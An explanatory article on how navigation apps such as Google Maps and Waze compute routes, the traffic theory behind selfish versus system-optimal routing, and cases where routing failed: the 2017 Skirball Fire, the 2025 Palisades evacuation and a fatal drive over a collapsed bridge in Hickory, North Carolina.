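# Navigation apps, traffic flow and individual safety

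## How a navigation app chooses a route and whose time it saves

A navigation app works out a route from a driver's position to a destination and gives directions along the way. Google Maps and Waze, both owned by Google, are among the most widely used, and Apple, TomTom, Mapbox and others offer similar services. Google's *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reported that by 2020 people were driving more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps.

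Navigation apps mostly look for the quickest route. Their objective, the quantity an algorithm minimises or maximises, is roughly one driver's travel time on one trip. Travel time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the driver cares about, which normally includes arriving unhurt. Courts, journalists and town councils have recorded cases in which this proxy failed, such as routes that led towards a wildfire or onto a missing bridge, or that filled quiet residential streets with commuters. Most of these failures trace back to particular steps in the calculation.

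### From a road map to a route

The app stores the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points are intersections, and the links are the stretches of road between them, called segments. Each segment has a segment cost, which is mostly the time the app expects a car to take to drive it. The app adds up the segment costs along each possible route and compares the totals.

The travel times come largely from the locations and speeds that other drivers' phones and vehicles report as they move, which engineers call probe data. Wazeopedia's *Traffic data*, a page of the wiki for Waze's volunteer map editors, describes how Waze calculates the times. A phone sends its position and the time to Waze's server, which works out which intersections the car passed, and so which segments it used and how long each one took. The server then averages the times for everyone who drove a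 segment in the same period. According to Waze's *Routing server*, Waze also times a segment separately for each way out of it, so a long wait to turn left does not increase the estimated time for drivers who go straight on.

A driver on a long trip needs speed estimates for roads that are still fifty minutes away, which live speeds alone can't provide. According to Wazeopedia's *Where do speed estimates come from?*, Waze blends a rolling average, usually over five minutes, with speeds from past weeks at the same time of day. Where it has no data, it uses the speed limit, which an editor has entered or the system has guessed from the type of road. The estimated travel time for a remote track that no Waze user has driven lately can therefore poorly reflect the condition of its surface.

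*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google predicts travel times. The system divides roads into segments averaging 50 to 100 metres and joins about twenty of them into a "supersegment". A graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes graphs as input, then predicts the time across each supersegment. Its inputs are live speeds in two-minute windows, average speeds over the previous 17 weeks, and the length and class of each segment. The model makes separate predictions for now and for 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. If the first supersegment of a route should take 12 minutes, the system estimates the time across the second by interpolating between its 10-minute and 20-minute forecasts, and it continues this way along the route. In Sydney, this method reduced the number of badly wrong arrival times by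 more than 40% compared with Google's earlier system.

Google relies more on historical traffic data for roads with little live data, according to its developer documentation. Historical data works well until conditions change suddenly. When lockdowns cut traffic by up to half in early 2020, Google had to change its models to favour the last two to four weeks over older patterns, as Lau describes. Engineers had weeks to adapt to the pandemic, but they may have only minutes in a fire or flash flood.

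Once every road segment has a weight, such as its expected travel time, choosing a route is a shortest-path problem. Edsger Dijkstra published the textbook solution in 1959. His algorithm searches outward from the starting point and records the lowest-weight route found so far to each intersection. It always continues from the unprocessed intersection with the lowest total, until it reaches the destination. Given one route with segments of 4, 5 and 3 minutes and another with segments of 6 and 5, it returns the 11-minute route. Other differences between the roads affect the choice only if the weights include them. Searching a whole country this way would be slow, so real systems simplify the search. According to Wazeopedia, Waze in 2011 heavily favoured major roads on any part of a long route more than 10 kilometres from either end.

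The apps also weigh factors other than travel time. Lau writes that Google Maps is less likely to recommend a gravel, dirt or mud road, and that it considers a road's size and directness. Waze adds penalties, from a few seconds to several hours, for features that routes should avoid. This extra time, which Wazeopedia calls invisible, is left out of the estimated arrival time but can keep the fastest route off the list. According to Wazeopedia, Waze also gives banned turns a high penalty instead of forbidding them, so that a driver can still reach a street where careless editing has marked every way in as closed.

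That is a sensible repair for bad map data, and it also shows how a penalty differs from a hard constraint, which no route may break however much time it would save. A penalty only lowers a route's ranking, so the search will still choose that route if every alternative ranks lower.

Companies do not publish their full routing formulas. Wazeopedia says its account of Waze's routing is based on observation, speculation and remarks by staff. Routes for the same trip differ between companies. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) compared routes from several services and found that they overlapped by about 76% on average.

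The app recalculates the route from the car's current position as new speeds and reports come in. Google Maps reroutes automatically when it predicts a jam ahead. A jam raises travel times on the main road while those on an empty side road stay low, so rerouting tends to move drivers towards empty roads, and the total travel time doesn't reflect why those roads are empty.

### How a closed road gets onto the map

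An app can avoid a closed road only if its data mark the road as closed. Waze says its closure data come from volunteer editors, public agencies and other partners, its own staff, drivers who report closures in the app, automatic detection, and a feed from Google's mapping division. Waze does not route drivers through a road segment while a closure is active. When reports conflict, it gives drivers' reports the lowest priority and removes them. According to an undated page of Wazeopedia, reports of jams and accidents inform other drivers but do not change the routing.

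If cars stop appearing on a road segment, the system can automatically mark it as closed. If an editor deletes that closure while the road stays quiet, the system creates a new one. When enough vehicles enter a closed segment within a short time, Waze suspends the closure and routes traffic down the road again. In an example from Waze, a closure is planned for 7 to 10 p.m., but cars are still passing at 7:00, so it takes effect at 7:15, when the road has emptied. When cars reappear at 8:30, Waze suspends the closure, then restores it after five quiet minutes.

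This logic suits roadworks that finish early much better than it suits dangerous roads, where drivers may have passed a closure because they missed the barrier or because it is gone. On a rural road with only a handful of cars a day, an hour without traffic is almost no evidence of whether the road is open.

The authority that closed the road is the more reliable source, if it shares the information. Google's *Make your geospatial data accessible and useful to everyone* asks governments to share their closure feeds through Waze for Cities, a data-sharing programme, and says the updates then appear in both Google Maps and Waze. Esri's *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* (2026) announced in July 2026 that governments using Esri's mapping software could now send closures directly to both apps. More than 100 communities were already contributing closures through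 Esri's programme. Where no authority shares closures, the app has only drivers' reports and guesses based on traffic.

The usual segment cost leaves out a good deal. The inputs that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues describe are speeds, times, lengths and road classes. They do not include the chance of a crash or a fire burning beside the road. Water on the road affects the calculation only if somebody reports a closure or cars slow down. The cost also omits the disturbance to people who live along the street and the delay that one more car causes to everyone behind it.

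### Wardrop's two principles and Pigou's two roads

That last omission has a long history in traffic theory. In 1952, *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, by the British researcher John Glen Wardrop, proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide among several routes between the same two places. Under the first, every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker, so "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the first was more likely to describe how real drivers behave and the second was more efficient. He added that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the roads, but he left both out because they were hard to model.

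User-optimal routing follows the equal-times criterion and gives each driver the best route for that driver, given what everyone else is doing. System-optimal routing follows the minimum-average criterion and assigns routes to minimize all drivers' total travel time.

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described the gap between what is fastest for each driver and what is fastest for drivers overall, using an example with two roads. Suppose a long road between two towns always takes 60 minutes, however busy it is. A short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if all of them do. The short road is never slower than the long one, so drivers who consider only their own trip all take it, and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes.

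If half the drivers take each road, those on the long road still take 60 minutes and those on the short road take 30, for an average of 45. No other split gives a lower average. If a share *x* takes the short road, the average time is 60(1 − *x*) + 60*x*², which is lowest at *x* = ½.

With 100 drivers, each car on the short road adds 0.6 minutes to the trip of every other car there. When all 100 take it, the trip lasts an hour, the same as on the long road. A driver who switches to the long road therefore loses no time and saves the other 99 drivers a total of 59.4 minutes. Economists call the delay a driver causes others an externality, because the driver does not bear it. A user-optimal app leaves this delay out of the segment cost. To reach the system optimum, the app would have to include it and compare roads by the total delay that one more car causes.

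The even split is also unstable, because any driver on the long road could switch and get there in about half the time. An app that serves each driver separately would recommend switching. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) points out that the selfish equilibrium also arises when a system assigns each user the shortest path, measured by current delay, even if the users are not selfish.

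The price of anarchy is the total travel time when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest possible total. Here the selfish outcome takes 60 minutes and the best one takes 45, so the ratio is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can never exceed 4/3, on a network of any size or shape, if certain conditions hold. The travel time on each road must be a linear function of the traffic on that road. The number of trips between each pair of places must be fixed, so congestion doesn't deter anyone from travelling. Each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic, and the traffic must have settled into equilibrium, with drivers judging travel times exactly. Roughgarden and Tardos called it unrealistic to assume that drivers are negligible and judge times exactly, and examined what happens without these assumptions.

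The assumption that travel time rises linearly with traffic is the least realistic, because real roads run freely for a while and then clog quickly. If the short road takes 60 minutes times the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, everyone still ends up spending an hour there, but the best split lowers the average to about 17 minutes, a ratio of 3.5. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) notes that the ratio has no upper limit for roads whose travel time approaches infinity as they fill.

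In the same theory, adding a road can make every driver's trip longer, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered. In a simple example, two routes connect the same start and destination. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers using it, but in opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes 90 minutes. If an instant link is added between the midpoints, all drivers use both of the stretches that slow with traffic, and each trip takes 120 minutes. An app that shows drivers a back street they didn't know about may act a little like that link.

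When drivers each choose their own fastest route, they lose less time on actual roads than the worst cases suggest. Studies of real networks find a price of anarchy close to 1, according to *The Price of Cognition and Replicator Equations in Parallel Neural Networks* (2024), and in theory it is also near 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic for a broad class of cost functions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a simulation in which routes close to the social optimum cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. That is compatible with a price of anarchy near 1, because time lost in congestion is only part of a trip, and the 30% came to between one and three minutes per driver.

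Everyone can sometimes gain without anyone making a large sacrifice. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) puts ten copies of Pigou's two roads end to end. Suppose that at each stage the fixed-time road takes 6 minutes, and the congestible road also takes 6 minutes when every driver uses it. Selfish drivers then take the congestible road every time and need 60 minutes in all. If each driver instead takes the fixed-time road at just one stage, with these detours spread evenly across the ten stages, everyone arrives in 54.6 minutes. They all save more than five minutes by accepting a route 36 seconds slower than the fastest one then available, which takes 54 minutes. Cheng and Jiang built the example to show how large the effect can be, and the same tolerance reduces travel time far less on a single pair of roads.

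Arora and Kreidieh (2026) wrote in *The power of collaboration*, a post for Google dated 7 July 2026, that the top navigation products routinely optimise routes for the individual vehicle and that system-wide optimisation is "not yet present". The post also reported an experiment with steering some trips away from congested roads. Google's fuel-saving routes also optimise for the individual, minimising each driver's own emissions, as the University of Minnesota project *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* observes. Early work by the project's leader, Michael Levin, suggests that these routes could produce more emissions in total than routes chosen for speed.

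### What ordinary routing saves

User-optimal routing can still help many people, most obviously those who would otherwise take a slow road out of habit. Google's best-known estimate comes from *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021), which simulated traffic in Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020. The model had 45,000 road segments and between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, cars followed routes that Google had observed from phones. In the comparison, a random group as large as the app's actual user base took the fastest route according to simulated live traffic.

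On average, the routed drivers cut their travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Those whose route changed cut their travel time by 12.5%. Traffic was light during the pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings on busier roads. The simulation also did not allow rerouting after departure. Some baseline drivers were probably already using an app, which would also make the estimate too low. However, simulated trip times at the peak hour differed from observed ones by about 25%. A larger limitation is that the study reports savings only for the routed drivers, not how their new routes affected anyone else's travel time.

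Cornacchia and colleagues come closer to that question, though they measured emissions, not travel time. They simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow an app from 0 to 100%. In heavy traffic, the first users cut average emissions, but the benefit generally levelled off or shrank as more joined. In Rome, high adoption raised emissions above those of a city with no apps, by 2.2% with Google Maps routes and 9.1% with Bing Maps routes. In Milan, some services still cut emissions when everyone used them, Google Maps and TomTom by 19 to 22%. In all three cities, drivers crowded onto fewer roads, up to 14% fewer at full adoption.

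The simulation probably overstates the crowding. To keep accidents and roadworks out of the results, the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic and could not respond to the jams their own advice created. A live app would have sent some of those cars onto other roads. Even so, time savings measured among an app's current users don't reliably predict what happens when nearly everyone follows it.

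### Three groups who can be harmed

The first people at risk are the driver and any passengers. They get hurt when the quickest road on the map is dangerous or no longer exists and the segment cost does not reflect this. This can happen with only one car on the road, so selfish equilibria do not cause it, and a system-optimal app that counted only travel time would make the same mistake.

People along the route, such as residents, pedestrians and local shopkeepers, bear the noise and danger of cut-through traffic (drivers who use local streets only to get past congestion on the main road), though they may never have opened the app. Their losses are externalities too, but even Wardrop's minimum-average criterion leaves them out, because it adds up only the time of people in cars. A route through a school street can therefore be best for the driver and for traffic as a whole, yet still harm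 the people on that street.

An app diverts some drivers for the benefit of others only when it pursues the system optimum. In Pigou's even split, drivers on the long road take 60 minutes, the same as if everyone had chosen selfishly, while drivers on the short road take 30. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of unfairness that would score this split differently. One divides the diverted drivers' time by their time in the selfish outcome, which gives 1. Another divides it by the fastest drivers' time, which gives 2. The third divides the average driver's 45 minutes by the fastest drivers' 30, which gives 1.5.

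In *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, Roughgarden changed the example slightly so that some drivers do lose time, and he called them martyrs. If the long road takes 118.8 minutes, selfish drivers all use the short road and need an hour. The system optimum sends one driver in a hundred the long way, which adds almost an hour to that driver's trip and saves the other 99 drivers 36 seconds each. The total travel time for all hundred falls by 36 seconds. This is close to the worst case for linear travel times, since Roughgarden proved that no driver in a system optimum then needs more than twice as long as under selfish routing.

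A planner can rule out such cases by minimising total travel time while capping unfairness. Su and colleagues show that capping the average measure of unfairness allows a total at least as low as, and often lower than, applying the same cap to the gap between the slowest and fastest routes. This is because the cap on the average is more lenient. In Roughgarden's example, the one driver who spent two hours on the road would barely raise the average.

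## The Skirball Fire of 2017 and routes through evacuated streets

The Skirball Fire began before dawn on Wednesday, 6 December 2017, beside Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. By mid-morning, drivers trying to get round the closed freeway were complaining that navigation apps had directed them into neighbourhoods under evacuation orders. Police warned the public about the apps that day, and a city councilman proposed a remedy on Friday. The streets were quick to drive because their residents had left, so the apps may well have estimated the travel times correctly.

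### A closed freeway in the morning rush

The 405 crosses the hills through the Sepulveda Pass and links the San Fernando Valley with the west side of Los Angeles. Firefighters responded to a brush fire next to the freeway at 4:52 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Fire Department's closing summary, *Skirball Fire Update* (2017). Pascoe (2017) reported that by 5:38 the fire covered 50 acres, with winds of 25 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), officials closed the freeway just after 5 a.m. and reopened it at 1:30 p.m., and in the meantime streets and freeways clogged throughout the city.

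Officials first ordered the evacuation of three streets in Bel-Air, the district east of the freeway. At about 7:10 a.m. the mayor announced a mandatory evacuation of a much larger area, bounded by the freeway, Mulholland Drive, Roscomare Road and Sunset Boulevard (23ABC, 2017). Pascoe put the number of homes at about 700. The Los Angeles Times reported that a resident of Bellagio Road, inside that area, received a phone alert with the boundaries at about 8:30.

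The area took time to empty. That morning, the Los Angeles Times' *Bel-Air brush fire* (2017) listed canyon roads that were still open but jammed with fleeing residents and arriving fire engines. The 101, the other main freeway out of the valley, was open and jammed too.

USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) gives the most detailed account of a bad route. In mid-morning, a reporter asked Waze for another way to the Getty Center, a museum beside the closed stretch of the 405. Waze suggested the back streets of Bel-Air, with a turn onto Bellagio Road, where a police officer was stopping drivers. The mayor had ordered an evacuation more than an hour earlier, but nothing in the app indicated a fire. On Thursday the app still showed no fire along the suggested route. Police did not reopen Bellagio Road until eight that evening, and then only to residents,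 according to the Los Angeles Police Department's *Skirball Fire Evacuation Update NR17367ti* (2017).

Other drivers complained on Twitter. One wrote that Waze had suggested a route through the wildfire to save eight minutes, and another that it was taking people into burning neighbourhoods. A third said that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still showed the 405 as a usable way to work. The third complaint describes an ordinary error, a missing closure on a major road. The routing through side streets is harder to fix, because nothing in the traffic data would have looked wrong.

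### Why an evacuated street gets a low cost

Navigation apps are usually right to treat an empty road as a fast one. Most empty roads are empty because few people want to use them at that hour, and a driver who takes one arrives sooner. This assumption fails in an evacuation, when roads are empty because they are unsafe.

In a motion dated 8 December, Paul Koretz (2017), the councilman for the district, wrote that traffic was heavy on the roads that remained open, so the apps recommended streets inside evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic". The probe data could have led Waze to predict a normal or faster than normal drive on those streets in two ways. The last few cars to leave may have moved freely and reported high speeds, or no phones may have reported at all, which would have left Waze with past speeds or the speed limit.

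A made-up example shows how strongly emptied streets can draw traffic. Suppose a commuter can cross the hills by a freeway, a canyon street or a long detour. On an ordinary morning, the 6-mile freeway stretch takes 12 minutes at 30 miles an hour. The canyon route takes 12 minutes for 3 miles of residential street at 15 miles an hour, plus 4 minutes on main roads at each end. On the morning of the fire, freeway traffic slows to 8 miles an hour, and traffic on the emptied canyon street speeds up to 30.

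| Route | Ordinary morning | Fire, no closure flag | Fire, canyon street flagged as closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12 min | 45 min | 45 min |
| Canyon street | 20 min | 14 min | unavailable |
| Long detour | 25 min | 38 min | 38 min |

Without the flag, the app recommends the canyon street, which is 24 minutes faster than the next best route. The flag makes it recommend the detour instead. The driver loses no time by taking the detour, because the 14-minute trip on the canyon street would have ended at a roadblock.

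The app would have recommended the canyon street even if it had kept its usual 12-minute estimate for the residential stretch, since the whole route would then take 20 minutes, against 38 for the alternative. The jam elsewhere accounts for most of the difference, and the evacuation adds the rest. A ten-minute penalty would not have changed the recommendation either, because it would only raise the canyon route from 14 minutes to 24. Changing it would have taken a closure or a penalty of more than 24 minutes.

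Closing one street may also just send drivers down another. If a parallel lane through the same neighbourhood takes 8 minutes and nobody has flagged it, the app will offer a 16-minute route along that lane. Keeping drivers out of an evacuated district by closing individual segments therefore requires finding every route through it.

The example also shows how a route into danger can harm people other than the driver. If the canyon street stays open in the app and no police officer blocks it, drivers will keep choosing it until it is as slow as the detour. Its residential stretch would then take 30 minutes instead of 6, for evacuees and fire engines travelling the same way as well as for the commuters. Koretz described a similar problem in a City News Service story carried by MyNewsLA. He said misdirected traffic had congested streets that officials were trying to clear for residents getting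 out and fire equipment coming in.

That part of the complaint is difficult to test. The Los Angeles Times attributed jams in and around the evacuation zone to the closure of the 405, and LAist's *How can we keep traffic flowing during emergencies like wildfires?* (2017) also reported that the closure pushed traffic onto neighbourhood streets. Hundreds of thousands of cars use the pass every day, and many of those drivers would have tried the canyons without an app. An app can add to the traffic there by showing the canyon routes to people who don't know them, but nobody measured how much it added that morning.

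### What the companies knew and when

Waze spokeswoman Chelsea Russo told USA Today that on any normal day the affected neighbourhoods would have appeared as off limits within an hour or two. She said the company had worked hard on Wednesday afternoon to update its maps, and that the police were relying on information from Wednesday morning. According to Carrier Management (2017), Russo also conceded that Waze had struggled to track the fires because they were moving so fast.

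On Thursday, Waze announced about 110 closed road segments and 16 shelters, and later that day Russo put the closures at about 150. Inverse reported about 443 closures and 22 shelters by Friday afternoon. These numbers covered several fires across Southern California, so they don't show how completely Waze had closed off Bel-Air in the app. The count of 110 dates from about 8 a.m. Los Angeles time on Thursday, some 27 hours after firefighters responded to the Skirball Fire and long after the 405 had reopened.

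Waze said it was working closely with the city's transportation department, but the department had identified only 13 of the first 110 closures, according to Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*. Waze also credited its volunteer map editors, but ordinary drivers could do less. One who complained on Twitter had tried to report the 405 as closed, and said the app rejected the report because the driver was not in the area.

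The city's procedures also delayed reports of closures. Transportation department officials told the radio station KPCC that a closure went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before the department reported it to Waze. The department had no such arrangement with Google Maps, which took some alerts from Waze. According to KPCC's report, *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (LAist, 2017), nobody sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. The mayor had described the zone in one sentence naming four roads, but the apps had no way to receive that description.

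Google had some of the missing information. On Thursday, web searches for particular California fires brought up a Google crisis map with public data on where they had spread. But USA Today found no mention of fire in the directions that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps gave from Los Angeles to Santa Paula, through an area with many fire closures. Google told reporters that it used both algorithms and manual work to account for emergency closures, and that these closures also appeared on the crisis map.

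Koretz told City News Service that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent a repeat. That seems too optimistic, because Waze already routed drivers around segments with an active closure but lacked prompt information that morning about which segments were closed. The motion was better aimed, since it asked the fire and transportation departments to report on how they were coordinating with app developers to keep drivers out of evacuated areas.

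### How strong the evidence is

On Wednesday evening the Los Angeles Times reported that police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were steering people onto open streets in burning neighbourhoods. GeekWire (2017) and many other outlets repeated the warning. A day later, police spokesman Mike Lopez described it more mildly, saying the department was advising drivers to use the apps with caution near the fires but was not telling them to stop (CBS News, *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires*, 2017). Lopez also told Carrier Management that police had originally told drivers, at a press conference on Wednesday, to take care and obey roadblocks.

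Officials gave somewhat different accounts of whether apps had sent drivers toward the fire. Rosario Herrera, another police spokesperson, told Jalopnik that the department knew of no specific case of an app leading a driver to a fire, and that its advice was preventive. KPCC reported that, according to officials, apps had routed some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders.

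Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at roadblocks turned back cars that apps had sent there. The accounts are consistent if the apps led drivers to the edge of the evacuated area and police stopped them before they reached any flames, as happened to the USA Today reporter.

The case rests on one journalist's test, a handful of tweets and some general remarks by officials. Koretz's motion cites no routing records or count of misdirected cars. KPCC was more careful than the motion, saying that the routing algorithms might have favored the roads because they were empty. The evidence is enough to show that Waze offered at least one route into an evacuated area, but not how many drivers followed such routes.

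None of these accounts links an injury to a route suggested by a navigation app. The fire department's closing summary lists three minor injuries, all to firefighters, and no deaths. The fire burned 422 acres, destroyed six structures and damaged twelve. Officers at the main junctions probably did much to keep drivers safe, and drivers could have been hurt if the fire had spread faster or fewer officers had been present.

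The city council was slow to take up Koretz's proposal. In July 2018 the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018), whose board had backed the motion 22–0, complained that it had been pending in committee since December. The motion was still under consideration that November, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. Council Seeks Solutions To Waze Traffic On Side Streets* (2018). A year later, the city council approved a different motion calling for an ordinance on traffic apps. Its sponsor, Paul Krekorian, was mainly concerned with shortcuts through residential streets, but Los Angeles Council District 2's *Krekorian Sponsors Mobile Apps Ordinance To Ease Traffic* (2019) also gave the Skirball Fire as a reason.

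### Fire outlines and evacuation zones in the apps

Google launched a wildfire map in Search and Maps in August 2020, after a pilot in California the year before. Weather satellites detect heat, and Google's software turns the readings into a red outline on the map. Google said Maps would also warn people approaching an active fire.

The outline is a rough guide. According to Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas*, the map refreshes at most once an hour and has a resolution of about 4 to 6 kilometres. The Skirball Fire covered about 1.7 square kilometres, roughly a tenth of the area of a 4-by-4-kilometre square. Officials closed the 405 within minutes of the first response, well before an hourly map would have updated. Google also cautions that the outline is not an evacuation zone and covers only large fires.

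Google's help pages describe an alert that appears when a driver selects a route into an area affected by a crisis, but the driver still decides whether to take it. There is a reasonable case for warning drivers without blocking the route, since Google acknowledges that the actual edge of a fire may be several miles from the edge shown on the map. An app that refused to use any road inside the mapped edge could keep drivers from taking the best way out.

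An evacuation zone is a better basis for routing because officials draw it along known boundaries. Agencies can now email Waze a polygon, a closed outline of the zone in map coordinates, and email again later to activate it. If Waze received the polygon in advance, its default route avoids the active zone even when that takes longer. Drivers whose destination is inside the zone get a warning and a chance to choose another destination.

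The zone works more like a very large penalty than a hard constraint. Drivers can still pick the faster route through it from the list, unless the roads are marked as closed. This is useful for emergency crews, who may need to go in, but it also lets commuters ignore the default and take the dangerous road.

The feature is weakest for fires like Skirball. Waze warns that if officials draw a zone during the emergency, its navigation may still send people through it until the map is updated. Waze's help page lists pilots of the advance zones in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach, but none in California. All of the listed places plan for hurricanes, which can be forecast days ahead.

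Counties can narrow the gap by drawing their fire zones beforehand. Genasys, a company that sells evacuation software to local governments, says its system does this and automatically sends road and zone closures to Waze. The company recommends Waze for navigating in an emergency, but tells residents not to rely on navigation apps because phone connections may fail. It advises them to learn several ways out of their neighbourhood in advance.

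### The evacuation jams of January 2025

Some of the most widely seen pictures of drivers trapped near flames came from the Palisades Fire, which began on 7 January 2025 on the western edge of Los Angeles. Thousands of residents left Pacific Palisades at the same time, and traffic stopped on Sunset Boulevard and the Pacific Coast Highway (Haskell, 2026, *Chaotic evacuation, traffic control during Palisades Fire was a 'huge miss'*). People abandoned their cars and fled on foot, and bulldozers later pushed the cars aside to let responders through.

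These drivers were leaving the danger area, unlike the commuters whom apps had sent into it in 2017. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* reconstructs the jam from traffic data. Two hours after the first report of smoke, cars in Temescal Canyon were moving at 9 miles an hour, and over the next two hours they slowed to 6. At 3:15 p.m. traffic on Sunset Boulevard near Palisades Drive stopped. The researchers point to the hills and bluffs that enclose the houses. An app with accurate live speeds would have treated those roads as slow, but residents had no other exit for it to suggest.

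Google (2025) said that Google Maps and Waze showed road closures and shelters during the fires. An independent review for Los Angeles County (2025) found that the county's policies on evacuation orders were outdated and contradictory, and that its emergency management office had too few staff. The police department's own review blamed delays partly on poor coordination with the fire department and on unstable communications, according to Firehouse's *LAPD: Lack of Unified Command Led to Chaos During Palisades Fire*. These failures could have caused traffic jams even if nobody had used a navigation app.

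Late evacuation orders would limit what an app could do even with better data. Keller, Lauer and Taxin (2025), in *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire*, found that the first order for the neighbourhoods closest to the fire's origin came about 40 minutes after some homes there started burning. An app that received that order instantly and routed every driver around the zone would still have been about 40 minutes late.

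## The collapsed bridge in Hickory and the lawsuit against Google

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drove off the broken end of a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, and drowned in the creek below. A large part had been missing since 2013. His widow, Alicia Paxson, sued Google and the private owners of the road. She alleges that Google Maps directed him over the bridge although a resident had reported two years earlier that it was missing. Google had years to take this bridge off its map, whereas the information the apps lacked during the Skirball Fire was only hours old.

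### What the complaint alleges

Alicia Paxson filed the complaint on 19 September 2023 in Wake County Superior Court. According to the complaint, her family had moved to Hickory in 2020 and spent the evening at a children's birthday party in the Hickory Woods development, about ten minutes from home. She drove their daughters back while Philip Paxson stayed to help clean up. He left at around 11 p.m. in the rain, through a neighbourhood he didn't know. Google Maps allegedly routed him along 24th Street Place NE and over the Snow Creek Bridge. His Jeep went over an unguarded edge and fell about 20 feet. According to WCNC, a Charlotte television station, state troopers found it at about ten the next morning, upside down and partly underwater.

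The complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that he was following the app. Lawyers use this phrase when a client believes something but has not confirmed it. Alicia Paxson told WCNC (2023) that he had put the directions home into Google Maps shortly before leaving. His phone or Google's records may be able to confirm this.

The evidence that Google received reports about the bridge is firmer, because the complaint reproduces Google's email replies. On 22 September 2020, a Hickory resident used the app's "Suggest an edit" feature to report that the bridge had washed away years before and that nobody planned to repair it. She wrote again on 11 November. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) quotes one report's warning that "GPS sends people down here" and that this was especially dangerous for emergency vehicles. Google thanked the resident and said the suggestion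 was under review. The complaint alleges that Google then did nothing, that other people also reported the bridge, and that at least one report included a news article about it.

On 10 October 2022, after the death, a lawyer sent Google another suggested edit. The complaint reproduces an apparent notice from Google that it had published the edit. But on 6 April 2023, Google Maps still offered a route from the party to the Paxsons' home over the missing bridge. SFGATE, in a report carried by Hiru News, found the same route on the Thursday after the lawsuit. By 5 p.m. Pacific time that day, Google appeared to have fixed the map.

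Google spokesman José Castañeda expressed the company's "deepest sympathies" and said it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. Google did not answer SFGATE's questions about the earlier reports or about why the road still appeared usable.

The family's lawyers also pointed to a competitor, MapQuest. WCNC compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed a break in the road where Google Maps showed none. This suggests that a correct map was possible, though the station did not establish when MapQuest made its correction.

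### A private road with no barriers

State troopers said they had found no barriers or warning signs at the washed-out road, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). There had been barricades, but accounts differ on what happened to them. Boston 25 News reported that troopers said someone had vandalised and removed them, while Fox News repeated a report that they had washed away. Neighbours put concrete barricades on both sides of the gap after the death.

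Both the county and the state transportation department told WCNC that they had no authority to fix the bridge because the road was private. According to the family's lawyers, the developers never handed the roads over to the state or made proper arrangements to maintain them. The original developer's company has since dissolved. A local newspaper had called the crossing a "bridge to nowhere" as early as 2014.

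The complaint names Tarde LLC, Hinckley Gauvain LLC and James Tarlton, whom *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* (Gilbert, 2023) describes as a real estate businessman affiliated with Tarde. It alleges that they owned or controlled the bridge or the land around it and failed to repair, light or barricade the bridge. A proper barricade would probably have saved Paxson regardless of the directions on his phone. Google could still be liable, because the law allows one death to have several negligent causes.

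The road's private ownership also helps explain why the map was wrong. Official closure feeds come from public agencies, and no agency was responsible for this road, so a resident's report was one of the few ways Google could learn of the collapse.

Ownership also affects who would pay. North Carolina generally allows a plaintiff to collect the full award from any one of several defendants whose negligence caused the same harm. If a jury found Google and the bridge owners liable and the owners had no money, Google could have to pay the whole award.

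### What nine years without traffic could have shown

The complaint alleges, among other failures, that Google did not use its traffic data to notice that no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013, or investigate why. When drivers cross an open bridge, their phones report positions on one side and then on the other. After a collapse, the positions show drivers turning back at the edge or never approaching it. Waze automatically closes roads based on gaps in traffic much shorter than the nine years the Snow Creek Bridge had been impassable.

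The longer a bridge goes without a recorded crossing, the stronger the evidence that it is closed. Suppose a phone reporting to the app crosses a quiet bridge once every ten days on average, at random times. If the bridge is open, the chance of seeing no crossing for *t* days is e^(−*t*/10), which is about 5% for 30 days, 0.01% for 90 days and practically zero for a year.

In this model, if 100 of a million such roads are impassable, a system that flags every road with no crossing for 30 days will find all 100, but it will also flag about 50,000 open roads. If it waits 90 days, it will flag only about 120 open roads, few enough for staff to check by hand.

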